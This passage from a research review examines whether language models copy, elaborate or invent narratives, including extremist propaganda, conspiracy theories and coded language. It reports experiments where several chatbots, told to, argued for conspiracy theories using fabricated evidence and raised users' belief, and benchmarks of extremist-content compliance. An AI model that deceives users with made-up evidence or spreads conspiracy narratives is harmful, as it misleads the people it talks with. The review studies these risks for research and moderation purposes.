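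Levy and colleagues distinguished theories that match the training text exactly, theories that follow the same ideas in other words, and "hallucinated" theories, which are neither true nor already in circulation. These categories are close to copying, rewording and invention. But the researchers had no access to GPT-2's training data, so they couldn't separate exact matches from rewordings and counted both as memorised. Their main experiment also couldn't detect inventions, because the crowd workers looked for known theories and a completely new one would have counted as no conspiracy theory.

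In a second experiment, the researchers had GPT-2 write 5,000 conspiracy theories on no particular topic at each of three temperatures, and compared them with Google search results. At low temperatures, the theories the model assigned the highest probability also tended to match existing web text most closely. This relation was much weaker at the highest temperature, which may mean that more of the theories were hallucinated. One published sample describes a secret American programme to create a super-soldier who can escape from any prison. The secret programme is a stock plot, and the prison escape seems to be at most an elaboration of it.

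Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured how much models copy when nobody is trying to make them do it. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, they gave the leading chatbots of 2024 ordinary writing tasks and searched ten terabytes of web text for matches of at least 50 characters, or roughly eight words. Such matches made up between about 7% and 15% of the output, depending on the model. Explanatory writing contained at least three times as much matching text as creative writing did, and half of the stories written from Reddit prompts contained none. Only about 2.5% of texts contained a matching run of 100 characters, and 0.01% contained a run of 1,000. People copied less than the models, and the median human text had no match at all, although some film reviewers had evidently plagiarised one another.

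Eight-word matches can easily occur by chance, and the web collection only approximated the chatbots' training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) avoided the second problem by using three models whose complete training data is public. The longest run of text shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens when the models were prompted with natural sentences, and 25 to 32 when they were given the first 50 tokens of a training document. With no prompt, the models copied about as much or more in three of the four combinations of model and data, but most of that text was software licences, code and templates.

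Models therefore copy little of what they write when somebody asks for a story, but a text made entirely of new sentences can still repeat a very old narrative.

### Telling the same story again

In Franz Kafka's short story "Give It Up", a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 continue the first part of the story 100 times. In 50 continuations the policeman tells the man to take the second left, in 18 he tells him to take the second right, and 16 mention a bakery. None resembles Kafka's ending. Any one of these would seem reasonable by itself, and a reader would notice the repetition only after seeing several.

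To measure this, the researchers cut stories into short segments and sampled 20 alternative continuations from each earlier point. GPT-4 then judged whether the events of a segment turned up again in the alternatives. The score of a segment is

SG = −(Σ λʲ ln pⱼ) / (Σ λʲ),

where pⱼ is the share of continuations starting after segment j that contain a similar event. The constant λ is 0.9, so continuations that branch off early count for more. An event that recurs in half the continuations from every branching point scores −ln 0.5, or about 0.7. One that recurs in a single continuation out of 20 scores about 3.0.

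Across 100 stories and television plot summaries, the human versions scored significantly higher than those by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3. Different models also produced similar plots. When the researchers scored LLaMA-3's stories against GPT-4's continuations, the scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, while the gap between LLaMA-3 and the human writers was more than 6 points. Paraphrasing ten human stories lowered their scores by only 4% on average, so this method comes much closer to measuring plots than n-gram counts do. The method somewhat favours people because it compares every story with what a model would have written.

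D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, also compared human stories with one another. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, with two human stories for each, and had ten models write to the same prompts. A judge read a reference story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. When only one of the two came from the same model as the reference, the judge picked it 80% to 90% of the time for most of the larger models. When the reference was a human story, the judge picked the other human story only 30.8% of the time, and so usually found a model's story more similar. The researchers suggest that the leading models write a kind of average narrative that is fairly close to many human stories but lacks their variety. An automatic method made most of these judgements. It agreed with human readers 82% of the time, and the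 human readers agreed with each other 86% of the time.

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, and found that 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. Just over half had a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character called Elias. Anthropic's Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The prompts asked for a story without saying what it should be about, which must have increased the repetition, but the results still indicate what a model does when the user contributes no ideas.

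Elias isn't common in the training data. Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo 3's data and found that only 3.8% of the stories used in its post-training contained any of the 11 words. Many of the stories without them were fan fiction, and some had adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult material, and toward the few inoffensive stories that remain. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, the most common story in a model's output can be one that was rare in its training data.

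In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation, that models don't understand what the parts of a plot are for. The best models they tested on Chinese web fiction identified only 36.4% of plot functions correctly. But the test used a handful of passages containing ten functions, and a writer can vary plots without knowing the theorist's labels for their parts.

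Some claims about convergence are overstated. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked models 100 open-ended questions 50 times each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers, measured with embeddings, was above 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study had no human answers for comparison, and that two answers to the same question will be similar even when their ideas differ. By their count, 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction.

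Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which models compared time to something else. A river appeared in 80.5% of the models' 750 answers, but pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers also appeared. A model that almost always gives one answer may still be able to give others, which can't be seen in an average.

### What post-training does to variety

The Olmo developers publish their models at each stage of training, so researchers can find out at which stage the models lose variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3 that started from the same base model (the model before any post-training). They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

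| Version of Olmo 3 | Training on sample answers | Training on preferred answers | Training on rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from the answers of only two other models and lost most of its variety at once. The Instruct version started from the Think model and recovered some variety, probably because its sample answers came from more sources. So the post-training data seem to matter as much as the method.

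In story writing, the base model's 16 answers amounted to 6.9 effectively different stories, and those of the finished Think and Instruct models to about 2.6. But the vocabulary became more varied. For the Think model, a measure of distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The finished models wrote much the same stories in more varied words, which may explain why Padmakumar and colleagues found that post-training made OLMo more original when they counted unseen n-grams. Some variety in content remained, since another test found that the stories still made logically different claims.

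Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, found a similar pattern when four versions of a larger OLMo model continued human short stories. In continuations of stories from *The New Yorker*, variation in style between stories was about six times the human level for the base model and about half the human level after post-training. Conflict dominated 47% of sentences in the base model's text and 7.5% in the finished model's, compared with 20% in the human text. Part of the first drop, between the base model and the next version, may be due to a change in how the researchers prompted the models, but they used the same format for all the later versions.

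Models with less post-training vary more but write less well. In the tests by Karouzos and colleagues, stories from the Think and Instruct models beat the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety in stories but won only about half of its comparisons. D K and Hatzel left the base model out of their study because it couldn't write a coherent story. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared a Llama base model with two post-trained versions in four small poetry contests. Human judges ranked the base model first for originality in all four contests, but never first for pleasantness.

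Attempts to make models' output more varied have mostly failed. D K and Hatzel showed each model all the stories written so far and asked for one as different as possible, but the new stories were still much alike. Raising the temperature helped only the version of OLMo with a single stage of post-training. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method meant to increase variety, but 61.2% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the Think model's written reasoning, which made its answers worse on hard tasks and hardly more varied.

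Other remedies have had some success. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of short metaphors, as measured by embeddings. This is consistent with the failure with stories, because a metaphor needs only one new comparison, while a story needs a new sequence of events. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) combined a base model with a post-trained one and got more varied turning points in long stories at comparable quality. Today's chatbots therefore have a strong tendency to write within a narrow range, but language models can write outside it.

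### Leaving the training text behind

The simplest way for a model to depart from its training text is by chance. Suppose it is completing a sentence about why the pumpkins died, and gives frost a probability of 90%, the brass band 9% and the inspectors of weights and measures 1%. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then divides each result by their sum so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

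| Cause of death | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 99.0% | 90% | 70.3% |
| Brass band | 1.0% | 9% | 22.2% |
| Inspectors | 0.01% | 1% | 7.4% |

A high temperature makes the inspectors much more likely, but also every other unlikely word in the text, so the story tends to become incoherent before it becomes interesting. The example also suggests why temperature has so little effect on post-trained models. If post-training had raised the probability of frost to 99.9% and left the inspectors at 0.01%, frost would still have a probability of about 96% at a temperature of 2.

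The preceding text, which includes the model's own earlier answers, can affect the output more than chance does. A conversation of a hundred exchanges about the pumpkins is a text nobody has written before, so its most likely continuation may also be new. Some long conversations have produced whole belief systems. It is hard to tell how much the model contributed to them, because the user wrote half the text.

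It is similarly unclear how much credit a model deserves when it combines distant material. A user who asks for a story linking librarians, drains and tubas has already chosen the combination, and the model only has to find the connection. Xu and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.48) between the scores of human and GPT-4 stories written from the same prompt, so some of the originality in both came from whoever wrote the prompt. A fair test of invention would need prompts that don't already contain the new idea.

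Search with feedback depends less on the user. A program generates many candidates, scores them, keeps the best and continues from it. Xu and colleagues tried this on one story, keeping the segment with the highest uniqueness score out of 100 candidates at each step. The result scored 5.3 points higher than a story GPT-4 had written in a single pass, and the researchers found it more interesting, but it took about 2,000 times as many calls to the model. A search like this improves whatever the score measures, and some of the apparent gain disappeared when the measurement became more precise. The story reached the human level when it was scored against 20 alternative continuations at each point in the story, but against 100 it got 3.8, which was 6.4 points below the human story.

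### The argument from mathematics

The best evidence that language models can do more than recombine what they have read comes from the mathematics of 2026. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts that decades of human work had brought the known bound down to about 2.37, and that many researchers expected the true value to be 2. The model cannot have copied the answer, because nobody had it. In the same month, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes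 their statement that the algorithm's main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

Every proof, whether by a person or a model, combines known definitions and rules of inference. If any new arrangement of old pieces counts as recombination, then people only recombine too, and the claim that models only recombine doesn't distinguish them from people. These results refute any version of the claim that does.

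It doesn't follow that models are equally good at inventing narratives. Software can quickly check a formal proof, whoever wrote it and however odd its approach. A program can therefore try many ideas and keep only the few that pass, and developers can use the results to train the next model. Narratives can only be tested by whether people take them up, which takes time and depends on events. Renaud Camus's book on the "Great Replacement" took four years to find an audience, so a program that judged narratives by their early reception would have discarded it.

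The available substitutes are poor. A uniqueness score is higher for events that a model would rarely write, whether or not anybody would believe them. Tutone and colleagues found that model judges may give every machine-written story full marks. Human raters are slower and don't select for originality either. In West and Potts's poetry contests, judges' preferences correlated at −0.08 with their ratings of originality and at 0.34 with their ratings of pleasantness. Developers use human preferences of this kind in post-training, so it is not surprising that the models' writing is agreeable and repetitive.

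The lack of a checker makes good new narratives difficult to find, but it doesn't prevent a model from producing new ones. A narrative can be new without being convincing, so even a program that paired a profession with a misfortune at random would produce some within minutes. Most of its stories would have nothing to connect their parts, like Boden's marbles in a bag. Models can connect the parts far better than a random program can, so they can probably invent narratives, but they have no way of telling which ones people would take up.

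### What this suggests about extremist text

The following expectations are inferences, because the story studies used harmless fiction and developers train chatbots to treat extremist requests differently.

Long word-for-word copying should be uncommon and mostly limited to texts that occur many times in the training data. Rewording should be very common. A post-trained model that agrees to write on a familiar theme should word it in many different ways but keep the same enemy and plot, and different companies' models should often produce the same versions. This similarity could help moderators. N-gram counts would make the reworded output look far more original than it is.

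The version a model produces most often need not be the most common one in its training data. Elias was rare there, but post-training made the name common in model output. By analogy, a chatbot might favour whichever version of a conspiracy theory is mildest or closest to ordinary political argument. This is consistent with the decline of conflict in fiction written by post-trained models. Models with little post-training should write more varied and more hostile text, much of it incoherent.

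Recombination and invention are likely to be rare in answers to short, plain requests and more common when the user brings an unusual idea, a conversation runs long, or someone generates many candidates and selects among them. In each case, a person supplies part of the novelty or does the choosing. Studies based on a single request and answer will therefore probably show very little invention, even if the model is capable of it.

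## What models produce when asked for propaganda and conspiracy theories

Researchers have been asking language models for extremist text since 2019, mostly to find out whether the text was convincing or whether the model would refuse to write it. Hardly anyone has asked for a new narrative, but the results still show how far the models went beyond existing ones on the tasks they were given.

### Early tests with GPT-2 and GPT-3

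In 2019, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained the finished model further) on white supremacist, Islamist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist manifestos. The white supremacist version took 10 to 12 hours to train on a modest rented computer and could not easily switch to another ideology. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) describes the results as convincing but bound by the training data, because the texts always kept the tone and grammar of a manifesto. The models were rewording the manifestos they were trained on, with some elaboration at most.

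GPT-3 produced extremist text after only a few examples in the prompt. When McGuffie and Newhouse asked it about QAnon without any examples, it gave neutral and mostly accurate answers. After they added three slanted questions and answers, it answered as a believer would and put the movement's usual villains in their usual roles. When they gave it part of a thread from a defunct neo-Nazi forum, it elaborated on the forum's old themes, writing further threads with their own topics but all "within the bounds of ideologies that were promoted" there.

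McGuffie and Newhouse took every example they published from the first or second attempt at a prompt. This guards against cherry-picking, but it also means they did not search many outputs for an unusual one. They judged the texts on consistency, accuracy and credibility, so an original idea would not have improved a text's score and might have lowered it.

A year later, researchers at CSET, a security and technology centre at Georgetown University, came closer to testing invention. In their report *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, they gave GPT-3 six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. The last column of the table classifies these tasks by the five degrees of novelty, but the classification is not CSET's.

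| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Result | Novelty the task called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme | Excellent, with little human help | Rewording |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a short prompt, such as a headline | Good, and consistent after fine-tuning | Elaboration |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten to suit another worldview | Reasonably good, in a small test | Rewording and elaboration |
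| Seeding | New narratives that could become the basis of a conspiracy theory | Easily matched QAnon's style | Invention |
| Wedging | Messages that divide people by religion, race or another trait | Credible within minutes, with human help | Rewording and elaboration |
| Persuasion | Messages meant to change views on foreign policy | Changed some survey answers, after humans had selected the messages | Elaboration |

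The seeding task is the only one that called for a new narrative. CSET's *The next QAnon conspiracy could be created by robots*, first published in Vice, reports that the researchers gave GPT-3 six real posts by Q, the anonymous figure behind QAnon, and asked for more messages from a government insider. According to the researchers, GPT-3 "creates its own narrative that fits within the conspiracy theory", with familiar villains such as Hillary Clinton. GPT-3 therefore elaborated on an existing enemy and plot.

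The task was supposed to produce new narratives, but the six examples set a pattern to imitate, and an output that blamed an unrelated enemy would have looked like a mistake. It would therefore be unfair to conclude from the results that GPT-3 had failed to invent anything. CSET may well be right that GPT-3 is in general "constrained by the data on which it was trained", but this task could not have shown that claim to be wrong.

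The researchers also noticed that Q's vague and sometimes nonsensical style suited GPT-3, since nobody expects Q to be consistent. If believers had decoded GPT-3's posts as they did Q's, they might have come up with a new plot that the model never wrote. The researchers suggested that a model could put out many narratives to raise the odds of one going viral, and the audience would choose which ones spread. For ethical reasons, they did not show the texts to QAnon supporters, so nobody knows how believers would have responded.

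### Passing as genuine

Propaganda that claims to come from a movement has to sound right to people who know the movement. *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (Baele et al., 2024) tested whether a language model could manage this for the jihadist group ISIS and for incels, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners. Baele and colleagues fine-tuned a model on genuine magazine paragraphs and forum posts and had it write imitations. They then showed a mix of real and synthetic texts to academics who had published peer-reviewed research on this kind of language.

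CREST, a British research centre on security threats, published some of the results in a guide. Experts who did not know that a model had written some of the texts attributed the fake ISIS paragraphs to ISIS in 87% of their evaluations. The figure for the genuine paragraphs was 1% lower. Other experts, who knew that some texts were synthetic, did only slightly better than guessing.

The model's output still needed a lot of human help. Even the best version of the procedure produced many texts that no reader would have believed. Most of the rest became credible only after someone who knew the group's jargon corrected small mistakes, such as inconsistent locations, and longer texts needed more correction. Only a small minority were highly credible without editing.

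CREST's guide explains why a general-purpose model can't do this without fine-tuning. Extremist groups write in the language of a particular niche, and readers from that niche quickly notice a text that gets it wrong. This makes authenticity a poor test of originality, because it rewards the model for adding nothing new. Suppose experts on the allotment leaflets had to pick out the ones gardeners wrote. They would probably accept a synthetic leaflet that blames the tubas in the usual phrases, but they would reject one about inspectors who make the kilogram heavier, because the gardeners have never mentioned inspectors.

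The person who corrects the output applies the same test before any expert sees it. A new plot will probably look like a mistake and be discarded along with the impossible geography. Baele's survey therefore shows that a model can reproduce a movement's wording and tell convincing small stories in its style, which is elaboration. Whether the discarded output contained anything new is unknown, and it would have been worth examining.

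### Rewriting propaganda that somebody supplies

In several later studies, researchers supplied the narrative and examined how models changed its style. For *Fakespeak in the Age of Large Language Models*, Alvestad, Põldvere and colleagues collected 19 propaganda articles written by people before ChatGPT's release. They asked five chatbots from four countries to rewrite each article in a more persuasive tone while keeping its topic, content and bias. The chatbots mostly complied without objection.

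One of the researchers then marked the persuasion techniques in all 114 texts. On average, every chatbot used more techniques than the human authors had, mainly loaded language, appeals to authority and appeals to fear. But the range of techniques was narrower, because common techniques tended to replace rarer ones such as name-calling. These findings are preliminary, since no second annotator had checked the markings, but they fit the general pattern that post-trained models vary their wording much more than their content.

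The task was to reword texts, but some of the chatbots' versions may have gone slightly further. For example, a chatbot that appeals to authority by citing a source the original lacked has elaborated on the original. Alvestad and colleagues counted techniques rather than claims, so we can't tell from their figures how often this happened.

*When Agents Persuade* (2026) had models write propaganda from thesis statements that the researchers had selected. The researchers scored the output with detectors, including one trained on two well-known collections of human propaganda and ordinary news. That detector had an F1 score of 0.98 (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) summarises the results as showing that GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral relied on loaded language, flag-waving and appeals to fear.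 The thesis statements already specified what the propaganda should argue, so the models had little need to invent an enemy. The detectors would not have identified an invented enemy anyway, because they were trained to recognise the techniques of existing propaganda.

*ConspEmoLLM-v2* (2025) presents a detector for conspiracy texts with a similar kind of change, to their emotional tone, such as from angry to cheerful. These texts may be hard to recognise, but they only reword existing ones.

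### Arguing for a theory that people half believe

Four experiments from 2026, in which chatbots discussed conspiracy theories with 3,996 American adults, provide the most detailed evidence of what models add to such theories. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which long conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by around 20%, an effect that lasted more than two months. The 2026 experiments tested whether chatbots could also increase belief.

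Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for believing and for doubting it. A model condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those whose ratings fell between 25 and 75 went on to the conversation. Half of them, chosen at random, talked to a chatbot that argued for the theory, and the other half talked to one that argued against it. They typically sent four or five messages and then rated their confidence again.

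The first three experiments, with 2,724 participants, used OpenAI's GPT-4o. One used a version that almost never refused requests after further training, another used the standard version, and the third used the standard version but told it to argue using only accurate and truthful claims. In the first two, the chatbot was allowed to make up evidence. The researchers detected no difference between how much it raised belief and how much it lowered it, and the standard version's ordinary safeguards did not prevent this.

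In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked with one of four leading models of the time, which were again allowed to make up evidence. The table covers the conversations in which the model was supposed to argue for the theory. A claim counts as false if it scored below 40 out of 100 in an automated fact-check.

| Model | Share of conversations in which it did so | Average change in belief (points) | False claims among those supporting the theory |
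|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Claude, Grok and Gemini lowered belief by 17.1, 18.5 and 25.3 points when they argued against the theories. Unlike most of the models in the experiment, GPT-5.2 usually resisted instructions to promote a theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of those conversations and refused in another 15.6%. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions.

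The participants supplied the theories, many of them famous, such as the Kennedy assassination and the Moon-landing hoax, so the enemy and the plot were mostly already in place. The model elaborated on them at length, adding arguments and evidence. It wrote an average of about 820 to 2,580 words per conversation, depending on the experiment, while the participant wrote about 120.

Participants whose chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory reported getting more new information from it than those whose chatbot argued against one. However, a combined score that also covered the strength of the arguments, their impartiality and the chatbot's cooperativeness slightly favoured the chatbots that argued against the theories, when the researchers pooled all four experiments and excluded conversations where a model didn't follow its instructions. The information was new only in Boden's psychological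 sense, that is, new to the person hearing it. Someone who has never read about the Kennedy assassination can learn a lot about it from a chatbot even if everything the chatbot says is already in books.

#### True facts and made-up ones

Much of GPT-4o's material was true. In the version with few refusals, 26.5% of the claims in favour of a theory were false, compared with 11.8% of the claims against one. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments.

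The third experiment examined this more directly by requiring GPT-4o to use truthful arguments. In 14.8% of the conversations, it failed to argue for the theory, often because it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in these cases. In the other conversations, GPT-4o argued for the theory, and its effect was 64% as large as that of the standard version, which had no truthfulness requirement. It emphasised suggestive facts, left out their context, and placed true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

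The allotment gardener who elaborated on the original leaflet did the same thing. The conductor may have bought a book about soil in March, and the band may have moved its rehearsals just before the first crop died. Confirming both claims would not have disproved the theory that the tubas were to blame.

This technique probably requires some skill in selection, but it produces little that is new, because the facts have to exist already. When Gemini or Grok supports an old theory with a made-up document, however, that claim may never have appeared before. This is more original, but it is still elaboration, because the new claim supports an old theory. Except for GPT-5.2, the newer models produced far more falsehoods than GPT-4o, so it may no longer be true that chatbots mislead people mostly with true facts.

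A low fact-check score doesn't show whether the model made the claim up or repeated an old rumour. The researchers extracted 60,979 claims from the fourth experiment alone, and somebody could search for earlier versions of the false ones. The share with a known source would at least set an upper limit on how much the models had made up.

#### Corrections and sharing

Everyone who had talked to a chatbot that argued for a theory then had a second conversation with GPT-4o, which rebutted the false claims one by one. Afterwards, people typically believed the theory less than at the start. This is encouraging, but the conditions were ideal, because the corrections came immediately and GPT-4o had the full transcript and even the first chatbot's instructions. Because the corrections came so soon, nobody knows how long the increase in belief would have lasted without them.

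In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and estimated how likely they would be to share it. This was the closest the experiments came to measuring uptake. After conversations in favour of a theory, the share of people who would post in support of it rose by 8.8 percentage points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though both increases fell just short of statistical significance. Gemini had no detectable effect. Across all models, conversations against the theories reduced the share by 23.9 points. Many people evidently became more inclined to believe a theory without wanting to be seen repeating it. Participants might also behave differently on a real platform. All of them had started out undecided, whereas it is mostly committed believers who spread and extend a theory like QAnon.

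### What benchmarks and audits record

Safety benchmarks contain far more prompts than these experiments had theories, but a large number of prompts does not imply a large number of narratives. Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues (2025), in *XGUARD*, tested six small open models with 3,840 prompts about extremist content. They generated the prompts by combining six lists:

4 formats × 5 speakers × 3 subjects × 4 aims × 2 purposes × 8 scenarios = 3,840

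Only the scenarios supply a story. The other lists set details such as the format (a blog article or a Reddit post, for example) and the supposed author (a celebrity or a militant group, for example). The benchmark therefore has eight basic storylines, all familiar, such as false rumours of religious persecution or unverified stories linking an ethnic group to terrorism.

However, the scenarios are vague and leave the model to fill in who did what to whom. Six models answering 3,840 prompts each produce 23,040 responses, and some of these could contain an enemy or a plot that nobody had thought of before. The benchmark would not record this, because it only rates how dangerous each response is, from 0 for a refusal to 4 for recruitment or attack planning.

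The share of prompts that produced extremist content ranged from 3% for LLaMA 3 to 97% for Gemma 2. These figures measure compliance rather than creativity, and LLaMA 3 also judged the responses, so its own low score calls for some caution. Abishethvarman and colleagues also tested whether the extremist responses could be sorted by aim, such as propaganda or recruitment. The sorting was correct in only 28% to 51% of cases, depending on which model wrote the text. An automatic judge that has trouble with this task would be unlikely to recognise a new narrative.

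Chatbot audits use conspiracy theories that already exist. In November 2024, FitzGerald and colleagues asked seven chatbots (counting two modes of Grok separately) scripted questions about nine theories, worded as a casually curious user might ask them. Five of the theories were well known, including those about the Kennedy assassination and the "Great Replacement". The other four were just emerging, such as the claim that Democrats had created and steered Hurricane Milton, which had struck Florida the month before.

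The emerging theories are more useful here because the chatbots had little or no training text about such recent events. If a chatbot had added details that were not already circulating, it would have been elaborating on the theory in a new way. FitzGerald and colleagues mention the danger that chatbots may embellish conspiracist ideas by hallucination. But their audit was meant to test safeguards, so they sorted the answers by how the chatbot treated the user's theory, including whether it showed empathy. To identify new details, they would also have had to compare each answer with what people were saying online that week. Grok displayed related posts from X next to its answers, so it might have been hard to tell its new details from borrowed ones.

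The audit found that safeguards varied greatly between chatbots and theories. The companies seemed to take particular care with racist theories and theories about national traumas such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Refusal rates for famous theories are therefore a poor predictor of how a chatbot would respond to an unfamiliar one.

Audits can also reveal AI systems directing readers to old material. The Conversation published an analysis of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, one of which cited a page selling a book by a prominent conspiracy theorist. In that case the software only pointed to a theory that a person had written.

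Some coding schemes would even count a newly invented extremist narrative as harmless. *Beyond the pale* (2026) examines how much extremist speech is in the training data of language models. It coded a text as extremist if the text contained a known extremist narrative, promoted extremist actors or authors, or repeated an extremist conspiracy theory. These criteria are reasonable for a survey of existing text, but applied to a model's output they would miss the story about the inspectors. That story calls for the county to chase out a group of people, but it repeats no known narrative or conspiracy theory and promotes no extremist actors or authors. The main experiment by Levy and colleagues with GPT-2 had the same problem.

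*ConspirED* (2025) takes a more flexible approach and classifies texts by the habits of thought that conspiracy theories share. Such a classifier might well label the inspectors' story a conspiracy theory, since the classification doesn't depend on who the villain is. But it would detect the same habits in the leaflet about the brass band, so it can't distinguish the new story from the old one.

### The missing test

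No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a model for new extremist narratives and scored their originality. The closest thing to a direct request is still Blaskiewicz's 2023 question to ChatGPT, which answered with a secret group planning a world government. In the other work described here, models at most elaborated on existing narratives, and in nearly every case the researchers had supplied the enemy or the plot, rewarded the model for imitation, or had no way to record an invention. These results are therefore weak evidence that models can't invent new narratives.

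Part of the reason is surely ethical. A successful study would produce new extremist narratives that researchers could not publish or test on the public. But they could learn a good deal from harmless stories. They could give a model and a few hundred people the same archive of leaflets from an imaginary village and ask each for a new explanation of why the pumpkins failed. Judges who don't know who wrote each explanation could then mark which of the five parts of the story had changed. Because the archive would be complete, the judges would know which narratives already existed.

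Researchers would still have to check for ideas borrowed from existing conspiracy theories. A model that blamed the pumpkins on a secret committee of bankers, for example, would be reusing an old story, even if it was new to the village. People would borrow ideas too, so researchers would need to measure the difference between the two groups. Even a clear result would not show how the same model behaves when the subject is extremism and its post-training pushes it to refuse. That behavior would probably vary between companies' models, as it did when the four chatbots had to argue for conspiracy theories.

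## New coded language and memes

A code word seems easier to invent than a plot, and language models readily coin words. But a coined word becomes a code only once a group of people uses it, and a model can't make that happen just by writing the word.

### How a code gains and loses its cover

Suppose one of the allotment gardeners starts writing "damp evening" to mean the brass band. At first nobody else understands it. The gardener explains the phrase to two friends, and others work it out from how the three use it. By midsummer most of the gardeners know that "another damp evening on Thursday" is a complaint about the band, while the rest of the village thinks it is about the weather. Then the parish magazine prints an explanation, and the gardeners can no longer pretend they are talking about the weather.

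*The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes a life cycle of this kind and judges how useful a code is by its sensitivity and specificity. In medicine, these terms describe how well a test detects illness and avoids flagging healthy people. For a code, sensitivity is roughly the share of insiders who catch the hidden meaning, and specificity is the share of outsiders who miss it. If 36 of the 40 gardeners understand "damp evening" and 190 of the 200 other villagers don't, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%. After the magazine article, the sensitivity might rise to 100% while the specificity drops to 20%.

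Many real codes are ordinary things with a second meaning. Oxford University Press (2024) gives the example of a sweatshirt with the number 88, which may stand for the year its owner left school or for a neo-Nazi greeting. Austrian Nazis post pictures of egg dumplings, Hitler's favourite food, on his birthday. That custom is now so well known that a policeman received a prison sentence for joining in. People evidently keep using some codes after outsiders have learned what they mean, perhaps because a code also shows that its user belongs to the group.

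Other codes stop working quickly. In 1988, George H. W. Bush's presidential campaign used a television advertisement that showed the face of Willie Horton, a Black convict, without mentioning race. Critics soon called it racist. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, looked up Horton's name in speeches to the US Congress and rated the speakers by their voting records. In 1988, extremely conservative members used the name. Soon afterwards, much more liberal members were using it, presumably to attack the advertisement, and it no longer worked as a code.

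The same word can also mean different things in two places at once. Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Who leads?*, studied three Swedish words, including the one for "re-migration", which sounds like a voluntary return but which insiders understand as deportation. They used embeddings and survey answers, in which people replaced each word with a plainer one, to measure how close the word's everyday use came to the hidden meaning. Shifts on Flashback, a forum with a strong anti-immigrant undercurrent, helped to predict later shifts on Familjeliv, a forum about family life, but not the reverse. The results support this pattern only partially, and the words were so rare on Familjeliv that the researchers had to estimate the values for some quarters.

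The hidden meaning therefore depends on how a group uses the word, and nobody can work it out from the word alone. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) traces new Chinese expressions to online communities, films and shows, public events and folk culture, all of which people share before the word appears. For instance, Chinese gamers call an inexperienced player a "vegetable dog". A model could have produced that phrase at any time, but it would not have had this meaning without the gamers who used it that way.

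### Explaining known codes and listing them

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 English-language codes, most of them American, from academic work, press coverage and public wikis. They then asked GPT-3 what 480 forms of these codes meant, wording the question 12 ways for each form, and one researcher checked all 5,760 answers. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so its scores are mainly of historical interest.

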